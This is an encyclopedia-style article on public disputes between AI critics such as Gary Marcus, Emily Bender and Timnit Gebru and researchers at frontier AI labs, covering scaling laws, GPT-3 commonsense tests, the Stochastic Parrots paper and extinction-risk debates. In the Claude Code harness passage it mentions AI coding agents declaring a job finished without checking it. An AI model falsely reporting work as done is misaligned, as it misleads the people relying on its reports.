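# Public disputes between AI critics and researchers at frontier AI labs, and their effect on the discussion of AI safety

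## Who argues with whom, and about what

Since about 2018, critics of artificial intelligence have argued in public with the people who build it, mostly on X (formerly Twitter), in email newsletters and in preprints (research papers posted online before or without peer review). A typical argument starts over whether a particular AI system can do what its maker says. Within a few replies, it usually widens to how fast the technology will improve, who will profit from it and whether it could end in catastrophe. Experts are also divided on these questions, according to surveys.

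The builders work at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their main product is the large language model, a neural network (a program that learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules) that learns to predict text and can then write, answer questions and use software tools. The labs improved these models largely by scaling, which means making them larger and training them with more data and computing power. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, restated this idea on a podcast in February 2026 while discussing a hypothesis he had in 2017. According to Infobae's *"La gran mentira" de la IA* (2026), he held that clever new methods matter little compared with computing power, data and the amount of training.

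Several labs want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system with the full range of human mental abilities, though there is no universally accepted definition. Some executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, say that recent models already qualify, according to TechRadar's *Quote of the day by computer scientist Judea Pearl*, which disputes their claim.

Researchers at frontier AI labs argue under their own names, which staff at companies of that size rarely do. Machine learning was an academic field before it was an industry, and its researchers kept the habit of signing their work and defending it publicly. Someone who helped build a model is also more believable about it than a press office. But readers cannot tell whether the employee or the employer is speaking. In a September 2026 post, Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic working on alignment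 (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend), put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Many people took the post for a communications blunder, or for fear marketing by a company about to sell shares to the public. Neither reading fits well, since Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that leading figures in AI have voiced similar fears for years.

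### The critics

Gary Marcus, the best-known critic, is a capability sceptic, someone who thinks current AI can do less, or will improve less, than its makers say.

Marcus, born in 1970, trained as a cognitive scientist at MIT, where he studied why children say "breaked" and "goed". In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) he argued that a mind needs explicit symbols and rules as well as something like a neural network, and he has made much the same case about machines ever since. He taught at New York University, where he is now professor emeritus, and founded a machine-learning company, Geometric Intelligence, which he sold to Uber in December 2016. He directed Uber's AI work until he left in March 2017. A robotics start-up and two books on AI for general readers followed. He became more widely known through his newsletter, which by November 2026 was called *Marcus on AI* and had over 123,000 subscribers.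 From mid-October to mid-November 2026 he published at least twelve posts, most of them about markets and company finances. OpenAI once had its own emoji of his disgruntled face, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called him a troll, as Stephan recalls in *„Investoren werden sehr viel Geld verlieren“*, an interview with Marcus for the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*.

His technical claim is that neural networks, however large, will never be reliable enough on their own and need conventional programming around them. In November 2026 he added that the labs had been doing this since late 2023 while letting the public believe their results came from size alone. Infobae's columnist compares the model to an expert locked in a room who can only pass notes under the door. A program on the other side, the harness, reads each note, carries out the request and decides what the expert gets to read next.

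In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the harness of its programming assistant, Claude Code, which had more than 500,000 lines. Researchers at two universities estimated that 98.4% of the code was infrastructure around one simple loop, in which the model requests something and the program carries it out. Marcus sees such combinations as the hybrid he has long asked for. The percentage is weaker evidence than it looks, because it measures how much code surrounds the model, not how much of the ability comes from that code. The columnist, who builds such systems for companies, reports that rules outside the model fixed some familiar faults, such as declaring a job finished without checking it. He also says the subject knowledge now comes from the model, while the harness handles permissions, tools and memory.

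Marcus said on the podcast Keen On America that AGI will come by 2100, though not in 2027 and perhaps not by 2050. He has backed some of his doubts with public bets.

AI ethics critics are mainly concerned with harm that AI does now, through bias, working conditions or the concentration of corporate power. Two of the most prominent are Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who used to work at Google. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) objects to the field's name, which she describes as a marketing term from its first use, in a 1950s grant proposal that needed one label for several unrelated problems. Today, she writes, the name covers protein prediction, chess programs, face matching and text generators, which creates the illusion of one thing that can learn anything. Her argument is convincing for protein prediction and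 chess but harder to sustain for language models, because a single model can translate, answer questions and write code.

Risk warners believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued this for longer and more starkly than almost anyone. According to Transformer's *Book Review*, he set out to build AGI himself but changed course when he realised that such a system could be very hard to control and perhaps deadly. On 1 April 2022 he announced, ostensibly as a joke, that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit he co-founded, had a new strategy called "death with dignity". His reason, quoted in Kraus's *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), was that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem "or even try very hard". By 2025 he was campaigning again, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone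 Dies*, which he wrote with Soares, called for an immediate halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI transformative but expect ordinary institutions to be able to govern it. They set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, and reject the habit of treating AI as a separate species. They expect the pace of AI's impact to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast models improve.

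Enthusiasts predict that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and doubters answer that clinical trials take years no matter what a computer discovers. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), who use this example in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think the doubters have found the right obstacle but should go on to ask whether drug testing can become faster without becoming less safe.

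### Why the critics are not one camp

How powerful the participants think AI is and how much they fear it vary separately, so a single scale from enthusiasm to alarm does not describe their positions well.

Gary Marcus doubts that AGI is near and has wanted strict regulation for years. In May 2023 a senator asked him for his three main suggestions, and the first was a check before release for models with large commercial impact, similar to the US Food and Drug Administration's review of new drugs. In *When dreams for AI sanity come true*, Marcus welcomed a June 2026 executive order along those lines, which he said he had never expected to see. By October he was telling Fox Business that AI would cost lives and that the industry could not police itself (Moriarty 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*). The following month he urged citizens to boycott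 AI until the companies fix it (ANSA 2026, *Gary Marcus, 'boicottare l'IA finché le aziende non la mettono a posto'*).

Marcus separates extinction from catastrophe in *p(doom)*, a 2023 essay named after insiders' shorthand for a person's estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone. He finds it hard to imagine AI killing every human in every corner of the earth. He thinks a catastrophe that kills one per cent of the population is much likelier, and that it would not require superintelligence. Mediocre AI in the wrong job could be enough, for example if someone put a language model in charge of military strategy. He answers the objection that nobody can calculate such odds by saying that people take precautions against engineered diseases without being able to calculate those odds either.

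Some of the people selling the technology fear it more than Marcus does. Amodei has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the labs of gambling with people's lives, Marcus (2026), in *Two dire warnings*, thought Coxon exaggerated what AI would do any time soon but found his account of thinking inside the labs plausible. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at the Vatican in May 2026 that every frontier lab works under incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing, and so needs earnest critics who do not share them. His remark is reported second-hand in *Is AI governance even the right conversation?*, a blog post by the consultancy Thoughtworks.

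The ethics critics and the risk warners get on badly. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking labs to pause the training of the most powerful models for six months. Marcus signed it. Two days later Gebru, Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, whose research the letter had cited, published a reply. They agreed with a number of the letter's recommendations, but wrote that it overshadowed them with "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined digital minds and left out the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, the flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. *Future Shock*, an essay in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, describes the reply at length.

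Kapoor and colleagues group the disputants in another way. They score views on two scales, one for how seriously a person takes AI's potential and one for how seriously that person takes the obstacles between a capable model and a changed society. AI chief executives who promise a century of progress in a few years score high on the first and low on the second. They observe that the same is true of some of the industry's strongest critics, who see slowing the models down as the main way to keep society safe. This grouping puts a risk warner nearer to the executive he is denouncing than to Narayanan. It also makes their own position, high on both scales, look like the sensible one, though a risk warner would answer that a superintelligence might remove the obstacles.

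### Three questions that people argue as one

Most exchanges mix three questions: what the system did, what that shows, and why the speaker is saying it.

In a dispute about AGI in early 2026, four academics argued in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus disagreed in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They largely accept what the systems did, including strong results on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems) and some correct solutions to open mathematical problems. But they deny that this shows general intelligence, which in their view means coping with new situations as well as passing known tests. They also remark that looser definitions of AGI have often spread alongside commercial incentives.

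The middle question matters most. The three authors' best argument on it is an old one from psychology, that the same behaviour can come from different processes. In the 1960s, experimenters trained pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The birds managed it even with pictures they had never seen, yet nobody credits a pigeon with abstract thought. One could reply that if a machine's answers are right, it hardly matters how it got them. Against this, the three authors point to a comparison in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. Their final verdicts often matched, but where evidence was thin, the people held back while the models still gave confident ratings. Matching scores can therefore hide differences in process that matter. A better model can overturn the authors' list of current weaknesses, such as trouble with long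 tasks, but it cannot settle what the word "general" should mean.

People also move, without noticing, from the question of how AI works to the question of what it can do. The novelist Cory Doctorow calls AI "just a word guessing program" because it calculates the most probable next word. That describes how the program works, but whether it can do a given job has to be tested. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* criticizes many writers for treating the description as if it settled that question.

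Motive is the easiest of the three to argue about and the hardest to prove. Marcus says that lab leaders hide their reliance on ordinary programming out of ego, and because a simple story raises money more easily. Others suspect labs that ask for regulation of seeking regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them to their own advantage. Critics with books to sell can also be accused of self-interest. Motives do not show whether a system passed a test, but they matter in deciding whom to believe when outsiders cannot run the test themselves. Bender has a justified complaint about how the news media handle this. Quoted in Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, she objects to "how expertise is being constructed" in the news, where industry insiders are readily believed whether they boast or warn, while critics are given the role of sceptics.

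### How an exchange runs

A lab or one of its researchers posts a claim, often based on a benchmark score or a striking demonstration. A critic reposts it on X with a counterexample, typically a screenshot of the model failing at something easy. Someone on the lab's side then answers that the critic used the wrong model or prompt, or switched off the tools. This is an argument about elicitation, the choice of prompts, settings and tools that bring out what a model can do.

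The elicitation reply is sound but limited. A system that fails a task under one set of conditions may still be able to do it, and a single success would prove that it can. But Quattrociocchi and colleagues count sensitivity to the wording of a prompt as a defect in itself. Both sides can be right, since the lab is describing the best a system can do and the critic is describing what a user can rely on. Retesting is a better practice. Kapoor and colleagues had AI agents attempt open-ended research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor's team plans to repeat the exercise regularly with improved models and better supporting software, so that it can revise the finding if the results change.

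Press summaries of these disputes tend to present two extremes and a sensible middle. Kahn (2025), for example, headlined his *Fortune* column *Why OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and AI skeptic Gary Marcus are both wrong*. Marcus does the same in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, where he notes that one admirer called Yudkowsky's book the most important of the decade and a newspaper likened it to Scientology, and puts the truth "somewhere in between".

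Arguments on X can reach a large audience quickly. Coxon's resignation post drew over 110 million views, and rivals answer each other there within hours. On 8 September 2026 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, quoted a post by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, about whether OpenAI had benefited from outside mathematicians' data in its work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Alpöge had singled out one sentence of OpenAI's statement and credited the company for coming clean. Marcus reprinted the exchange in his newsletter within a day and called the same sentence vague and evasive.

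Newsletters, most of them on Substack, allow longer arguments and keep a record of earlier ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, reprints posts from X every week and answers them one by one. In *AI #191*, from October 2026, he responds to a thread about AI juries, objecting that a jury exists mainly to check power and only secondarily to be accurate. Journalists also draw on newsletters. For example, the political news site Talking Points Memo sent readers to Marcus in *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*. Preprints provide methods and numbers that others can check, but no referee checks them for mistakes before they circulate.

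On LessWrong, the discussion forum that Yudkowsky founded, readers closely examined what Altman said at the 2023 Senate hearing where he and Marcus both testified. One member posted long notes on the hearing, titled *Some quotes from Tuesday's Senate hearing on AI*. Altman had told the senators on 16 May that OpenAI had no plans to start on GPT-5 in the next six months. When work on GPT-5 was confirmed on 13 November, a commenter checked whether six months had passed, counting first in calendar months and then in thirty-day months. Another pointed out that having no plans to do something is different from planning not to do it.

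## 2018 to 2021: Marcus, LeCun and Bengio, and the dispute over language models at Google

On 2 January 2018 Marcus posted a preprint that started a years-long dispute about deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers between input and output. Since 2012 the technique had become the dominant method in image and speech recognition, and parts of the press had begun to treat it as a general recipe for intelligence. In *Deep Learning*, Marcus (2018) listed ten weaknesses, including that such networks need huge amounts of data, cope badly when a task changes slightly, and cannot tell cause from correlation. He concluded more mildly than the paper's reputation suggests, calling deep learning "one tool among many" and seeing no need to abandon it.

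Marcus thought one weakness lay beneath most of the others, and he illustrated it with an experiment he had run in 1997.

### The network that could not copy odd numbers

The task was to return whatever number came in, so that 12 gives 12. Marcus wrote the numbers in binary and gave the network one input node and one output node for each digit, with a hidden layer in between. Marcus (2020) gives a four-digit version in *The Next Decade in AI*. The network trains on 0010, 0100, 1000 and 1010, which are 2, 4, 8 and 10. It then correctly copies 0110, 1100 and 1110, which were not in its training data. But given 1111 (15), it returns 1110 (14).

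The cause lies in how such networks learn. After each example, an algorithm called backpropagation compares the output with the right answer and adjusts every connection a little to reduce the error. The adjustment is Δw = η·δ·x, where x is the signal from the sending node, δ is the error at the receiving node and η is a small constant. Every training number was even, so the rightmost input was always 0. This made the adjustment 0 as well, so the connections from that input never changed. The rightmost output should also have been 0 every time, so the network learned to keep it off. Learning to copy the other three digits did not help, because each output node has its own connections.

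Researchers call this a failure outside the training distribution, the range of cases the training examples come from. The number 1110 was new to the network, but it differs from the training examples only in digits that already varied among them. The number 1111 ends in 1, which no training example did. Marcus added more hidden nodes and layers, but the result stayed the same.

The four examples fit the rule "copy three digits, then write 0" as well as they fit "copy the number", the rule a person would guess. The network's answer is therefore consistent with the examples. It lacks the human preference for treating all the digits alike, though engineers can sometimes build one in. Marcus granted that convolution, which reuses the same connections at every position in an image, solves a closely related problem, and that his 1997 networks were simpler than modern ones.

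Marcus denied that anyone had a general remedy, and he cited newer evidence. In 2017, Robin Jia and Percy Liang added an irrelevant sentence to the passages that sixteen question-answering systems had to read, and the systems' average accuracy fell from 75% to 36%.

### What LeCun conceded and what he rejected

The first long reply came a day later from Thomas Dietterich, a senior machine-learning researcher, in at least ten tweets. He called the paper disappointing. He wrote that deep networks build internal representations as well as matching inputs to outputs, and that their translations were better than anything rule-based AI had produced. Yann LeCun, a founder of deep learning who ran AI research at Facebook, said Dietterich was "exactly right". According to Synced's *Gary Marcus’ Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018), LeCun also suggested that Marcus had confused deep learning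 with supervised learning, which learns from examples labeled by people, and said Marcus had made "exactly zero" valuable recommendations.

LeCun's complaint about supervised learning was fair in one respect, because large language models learn from unlabelled text and so avoid much of the need for labelled data that Marcus described. But Marcus had discussed unsupervised learning in the same paper, as one of four ways forward.

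Marcus and LeCun had been friends. In October 2017 they debated at New York University, starting from a list of points they agreed on, and had dinner together afterwards. In *Some things @GaryMarcus might say*, Marcus writes that the break came when LeCun called the 2018 paper "mostly wrong".

Marcus and LeCun clashed again that November, after Marcus shared an interview with Yoshua Bengio, like LeCun a founder of deep learning. Bengio said in it that the field had to extend deep learning to reasoning and causality, and Marcus pointed out that he had written much the same in 2012. On 26 November LeCun conceded that something was missing, since deep learning existed and AGI did not, and wrote that the interesting question was what was missing. In the posts that The Next Web reprinted in *World renowned AI experts duke it out on Twitter*, he insisted only that deep learning would be "part of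 the solution".

Marcus thought so too. Their real disagreement was over symbol manipulation, in which a program applies explicit rules to variables, as ordinary software does. Marcus wanted to combine this with neural networks, but LeCun dismissed the proposal. LeCun defined deep learning very broadly, as "gradient-based learning of non-linear functions", so by that definition almost any system that learns by gradual adjustment would prove him right.

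Marcus and LeCun also disagreed about who was entitled to criticise. In an essay for Nautilus, Marcus wrote that LeCun had denied him the right to speak because he did not develop algorithms. LeCun had told Marcus to stop making a career of criticism without offering practical alternatives. LeCun then added that a critic obviously does not need an alternative, but that someone who wants credit for a solution has to propose one.

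### The Montreal debate

During 2019 Marcus kept up the argument on Twitter, and in October he turned to OpenAI's demonstration of a robot hand solving a Rubik's Cube. He pointed out that a conventional program, Kociemba's algorithm, had worked out the moves, while the neural network had learned to handle the cube. According to *A Smoldering Conflict Flares*, others replied that the network could have learned the solution too, with more training. Marcus's description of the system OpenAI had built was still correct.

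On 23 December Marcus met Bengio at Mila, the AI institute in Montreal, for a two-hour debate that the organisers streamed live. Vincent Boucher of Montreal.AI moderated. Each gave a short presentation, then they talked to each other and took questions from the audience.

Marcus argued for his hybrid of neural networks and symbolic rules. Twelve days earlier at NeurIPS, the field's largest conference, Bengio had compared current deep learning to what psychologists call "system 1", the fast, automatic thinking of a driver on a familiar road. He said it lacked "system 2", the slow, deliberate thinking the same driver needs in an unfamiliar city.

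Bengio wanted neural networks to learn system 2 as well. He argued against going back to symbolic AI because engineers have to write its rules by hand, so it cannot improve simply by getting more data and computing power, and because it handles uncertainty badly. He proposed extending attention, the mechanism that lets a network focus on the relevant parts of its input, so that it could work with named values much as a program works with variables. TechTalks' *System 2 deep learning* (2019) reports that when a listener at NeurIPS called this a hybrid, Bengio said it was not.

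Bengio and Marcus turned out to hold similar views in Montreal. Both regarded the failure to generalise beyond the training distribution as the central weakness of existing networks. AIhub's *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI* (2020) records common ground on building hybrid systems and disagreement over terminology and history. Marcus noticed that Bengio spoke of passing variables by name, a standard technique of symbolic programming.

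Marcus and Bengio continued the argument online, exchanging five posts between 26 December and 1 January. They disagreed mostly about what "deep learning" means, which no experiment could settle. If the term covers any network that learns by gradual adjustment, Bengio's plan counts as deep learning. If it covers only the methods that succeeded in 2012, Marcus could say that the field was coming round to his view.

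A year later Marcus said the debate had been about whether big data and deep learning alone were enough for AGI, according to Synced's *The Debate of the Next Decade* (2020). But Bengio had opened his NeurIPS talk by doubting that they were, and nobody on the stage in Montreal argued that progress would come mainly from scale. Others were pursuing that idea, and in May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters.

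### The GPT-3 test

Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, repeatedly asked OpenAI for research access to GPT-3. The company put them off while giving journalists access, and Marcus and Davis called this a serious breach of scientific ethics. Their colleague Douglas Summers-Stay, who already had access, ran their prompts.

On 22 August, Marcus and Davis published some of the results in *MIT Technology Review* as *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020). In one, the prompt describes a thirsty person with a cold who stirs a teaspoon of grape juice into cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3's completion was "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3's solution was to cut the door in half with a table saw. Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 had learned how words go together but nothing about the world, and that a hundredfold increase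 in data over its predecessor had helped "only a bit".

The full record is less damning than the article. In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, Marcus and Davis list 157 tests, with 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 answers they call flawed. Nearly every prompt appears twice, once at a temperature of zero and once with Summers-Stay's preferred settings, which included a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. At zero, GPT-3 always chose the most probable next word, while Summers-Stay's settings allowed more variety.

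GPT-3's answers depended on its settings. With Summers-Stay's own settings, it solved the table problem by taking the table apart. At temperature zero, it gave a sensible ending to a story about stirring lemonade with a cigarette, but the article printed the other version, which turns to the founding of a cremation association. In both cases the magazine printed the failure, and readers could find the success only by following the link to the full list.

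The test was open to other objections. Marcus and Davis designed the questions to be hard. They also tried them out on AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and threw out those it answered reasonably, without keeping count. They called the totals "essentially meaningless". With one answer per setting, nobody could tell a typical reply from an unlucky one. Some of the marking was also harsh. After a prompt in which a diner tries to drink soup with his eyeglasses, GPT-3 had him ask a neighbour to share a spoon. They marked this as a failure on the grounds that nobody does that in a restaurant.

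*GPT-3* (2020), a July blog post about writing fiction with the model, had already raised the larger objection, that a failure proves only that the prompt did not work. Marcus and Davis anticipated this. They showed that GPT-3 got the juice question right when a long introduction explained that some mixtures were dangerous and others safe, and then offered two answers to choose from. They complained that a user cannot know in advance which wording will work. That is a good argument against relying on GPT-3 for advice about drinks, but a weaker one for their claim that the model had no grasp of the world, because there would be no reason to expect a system without any to improve when the question became clearer.

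Most of these failures have since disappeared. In March 2022 the blog post *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* described a question about the effects of Donald Trump's tweets. GPT-3 had earlier answered it with nonsense about corn and krill, but now gave the same sensible answer every time. The title suggested that OpenAI had fixed answers known to be embarrassing. But that January the company had also introduced a version of GPT-3 trained on people's rankings of its answers, which made it much better at answering a question instead of continuing a text.

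Fixing individual prompts would not have helped with new questions of the same kind, which later models routinely answer correctly. One question that GPT-3 failed in 2020 came from a 1972 doctoral thesis and concerned a child who already owns a top and does not want another. Marcus and Davis said it was still beyond the reach of AI, but today's models answer it easily. They were right that GPT-3 was unreliable, but wrong to treat these mistakes as a sign of what language models could never learn.

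### LeCun and Gebru on a face-generating model

In June 2020, two months before that test, LeCun had argued with another critic about a different kind of fault. Researchers at Duke University had released PULSE, a program that turns a pixelated photograph of a face into a sharp one. It cannot recover the lost detail, so it searches the faces a neural network can generate until it finds one that would look the same when pixelated. A Twitter user gave it a pixelated picture of Barack Obama, and it produced the face of a white man.

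LeCun explained that the network had learned from a collection of mostly white faces. He wrote that the same system, trained on pictures from Senegal, would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, replied that she was tired of this framing and that the harm from machine learning cannot be reduced to biased data. People also decide what to build, whom to test it on and whether to release it. In 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini had tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, yet the companies had put the programs on sale.

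LeCun was right that the training pictures mattered, but the program's design also contributed. The artist Mario Klingemann found that starting the search from different random points was enough to produce more varied faces. LeCun had also said that bias should worry the engineers who deploy products more than researchers, and Gebru's supporters saw this as the attitude she was objecting to.

By then many people were arguing about manners. Some thought Gebru had been rude to a colleague who was trying to explain something, and others thought LeCun was lecturing an expert on her own subject. LeCun wrote that he admired her work and regretted that the way he had communicated had become the focus of the discussion. He then asked people to stop attacking her and left Twitter for a time. He later became one of the best-known critics of warnings that AI could cause human extinction.

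### "Stochastic Parrots" and Gebru's departure from Google

That autumn Gebru, Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who co-led Gebru's team, wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?* Google was then building large language models into its search engine.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that building ever larger language models harms people who benefit little from them. Training uses a great deal of energy, while the people most exposed to climate change gain least from the models. Text scraped from the internet over-represents the people who post most, so a larger collection is not necessarily more diverse, and it soon becomes too large for anyone to document or check. The paper also argues that pursuing higher benchmark scores drew effort away from research into language understanding. It recommends putting more resources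 into choosing and documenting data, and considering possible harms before building a model.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) called a language model a "stochastic parrot", a system that strings together pieces of language according to how they usually combine, with no reference to meaning. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. The Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025) credits the paper with establishing the term. Because readers supply the meaning themselves, they may trust fluent text more than it deserves.

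Bender and Alexander Koller had argued for this view earlier in 2020 with a thought experiment about an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded islanders and learns to imitate their messages. When one of them asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks, the octopus can't give useful advice because it has no experience of bears or sticks. The usual reply is that predicting text well enough may require a model of what the text is about. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello and found that its internal signals encoded the position on the board. This is evidence against the view that such networks merely stitch sequences together, at least in a small, orderly domain.

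The energy argument relied partly on an estimate that one elaborate training procedure had released 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. In 2021 a group of mostly Google researchers, including the company's head of AI, Jeff Dean, calculated that the figure was 88 times too high. The argument about data has held up better, since later language models reproduced prejudices from their training text.

In November 2020 Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its employees. She replied with conditions, including that Google tell her who had objected and why, and wrote that if it refused she would arrange a date to leave. She also sent colleagues an angry email about the company's record on diversity. On 2 December she announced that Google had fired her. A manager had written to accept her resignation with immediate effect, citing her email to colleagues.

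Dean told staff that the team had submitted the paper for internal review one day before the conference deadline, instead of the required two weeks, and that the paper left out research on more efficient models and on ways to reduce bias. He said Gebru had set conditions that Google could not meet, and that the company respected her decision to resign. Gebru said she had not resigned. Members of her team published figures showing that reviewers regularly approved papers at very short notice.

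In both accounts, Gebru offered to leave at some later date if Google refused her conditions. Google made her departure immediate, which is hard to describe as simply accepting a resignation. Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a protest letter, and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised for the distrust the episode had caused but did not say the decision was wrong. In February 2021 Google dismissed Mitchell, who had been searching her work email for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google said she had moved confidential files out of the company. The paper appeared in March, with Mitchell listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

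### Habits these years set

Single failures became the usual evidence in these disputes. In November 2018 a study showed image-recognition networks mistaking a school bus on its side for a snowplough, and Marcus called on people to stop pretending that object recognition was solved. LeCun asked sarcastically why Facebook had a huge team working on it if it was solved. The failure was real and worth knowing about, but Marcus was using it to refute a claim LeCun had not made. Many later arguments over screenshots of AI errors have followed the same pattern.

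The dispute also came to include complaints about tone. In February 2019 Marcus said in Synced's *AI Hasn’t Found Its Isaac Newton* (2019) that LeCun was attacking his credentials because LeCun had no good answer to his arguments. He also objected that LeCun portrayed him as thinking deep learning was terrible, when he thought it was insufficient. Quarrels about conduct have drawn larger audiences than the technical points behind them, perhaps because outsiders can judge rudeness more easily than whether a model generalises beyond its training distribution.

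Companies had begun to control the evidence. OpenAI decided who could test GPT-3, and Google decided what its own researchers could publish about language models. Marcus and Davis, by contrast, put all 157 of their test results online, including the successes, and some of the harshest attacks on the test used those results.

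## 2022 to 2024: from scaling to extinction risk and the US Senate

On 10 March 2022, Marcus published an essay in Nautilus, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, arguing against the idea that a bigger model would fix GPT-3's mistakes. He opened with a 2016 prediction by Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Bengio for work on deep learning. Hinton had advised people to stop training radiologists because deep learning would read scans better than they could within five years. Marcus wrote that by 2022 deep learning had not replaced a single radiologist.

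Researchers had shown that larger models predict words better, but Marcus argued that predicting words is not the same as understanding them. He also noted that the so-called scaling laws were only observed trends, like the steady improvement of computer chips, and could stop, and he suspected they were already stopping. DeepMind and others had found that size helped less with truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, and Google researchers had concluded that bigger models became more fluent without becoming more trustworthy.

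Marcus cited a 2021 contest in NetHack, an old dungeon game that generates a new map each time, as evidence for his hybrid approach. A program built entirely on hand-written rules beat the best deep-learning entry by about three to one. He argued that a player who cannot memorise the map has to reason about the objects in it.

The title was stronger than the text, in which Marcus wrote only that deep learning "may" be running into limits. His opponents mostly argued against the title. In April, shortly after OpenAI unveiled its image generator DALL-E 2, Altman posted on Twitter that he would like "the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic". He named nobody, but Marcus thought Altman was ridiculing him for saying that deep learning would not lead to AGI.

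In May 2022 DeepMind published Gato, a single neural network that could play Atari games, caption pictures and stack blocks with a robot arm. It reached at least half of an expert's score on 450 of its 604 tasks. When a journalist wrote that Gato was not a path to AGI, Nando de Freitas, one of the researchers behind it, replied, "The Game is Over!" He wrote that everything now depended on scale, though his list of remaining work also included better memory and new kinds of data. Asked how far Gato was from passing a Turing test, in which a machine must be mistaken for a human in conversation, he answered, "Far still". Marcus objected that doing many tasks is different from doing them reliably, and reprinted some of Gato's faulty captions.

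### What a scaling law predicts

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Researchers test it on text it has not seen and record the probability p it gave to each token that came next. The average of −ln p is the model's loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. No model can reach zero on ordinary text, because writers are not entirely predictable.

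In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls along a smooth curve as a model gets more computing power, data and parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside it. The software podcast CoRecursive reproduces their plots. A common form of the law is

L(C) = L₀ + A·C^(−α)

where C is computing power, L₀ is the part of the loss that no amount of computing can remove, and A·C^(−α) is the reducible error. The exponent α sets how fast that error shrinks.

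If α is 0.05, close to what Kaplan's team measured for computing power, then ten times as much computing leaves about 89% of the reducible error. A hundred times as much leaves 79%, and a thousand times as much leaves 71%. Halving the reducible error would take 2^20 times as much computing, or roughly a million times.

Both sides could therefore cite the formula. Enthusiasts could stress its predictability, since a lab can train several small models, draw the curve and estimate the loss of a huge one before paying for it. Sceptics could answer that every further cut of 11% costs ten times as much as the one before. Altman later described much the same relation cheerfully, writing that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* objects that nobody has shown that intelligence is a quantity.

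The formula also has no term for skills. Loss is an average over many tokens, most of them easy to predict, such as the closing bracket in a line of code. Whether a model knows that grape juice is harmless may affect only a few tokens and barely change the average.

A model can also gain a skill abruptly while its loss falls gradually. If a calculation has ten steps that must all be right, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes correctly in about 11% of attempts (0.8¹⁰). At 95% per step, it succeeds 60% of the time. Someone watching only the loss would see steady progress but could not predict when the model would start passing the test.

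The weaknesses that Marcus listed were real, and size alone had not fixed them. But on 4 April 2022, less than four weeks after his essay, Google announced PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters that solved 58% of a set of school mathematics problems when prompted to write out its steps. The same prompting did little for small models. Marcus had said that scaling was faltering on reasoning, among other abilities, but with this prompting reasoning improved with size.

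### Whether there was a wall

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a year after the essay, and one of Marcus's readers later used this to criticize its title. Marcus has since told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not produce AGI. That is a fair description of most of the essay, but he also suggested in it that diminishing returns might already have begun, and GPT-4 was a large advance on GPT-3.

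Marcus's case looked stronger in late 2024. Newspapers reported that labs were gaining less than they hoped from scaling up pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Marcus declared himself vindicated, and Altman posted "there is no wall". In February 2025 GPT-4.5, a very large model, disappointed many people, and GPT-5 used less computing power for pretraining. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributed the lull to a chip shortage and the discovery of cheaper ways to improve a model.

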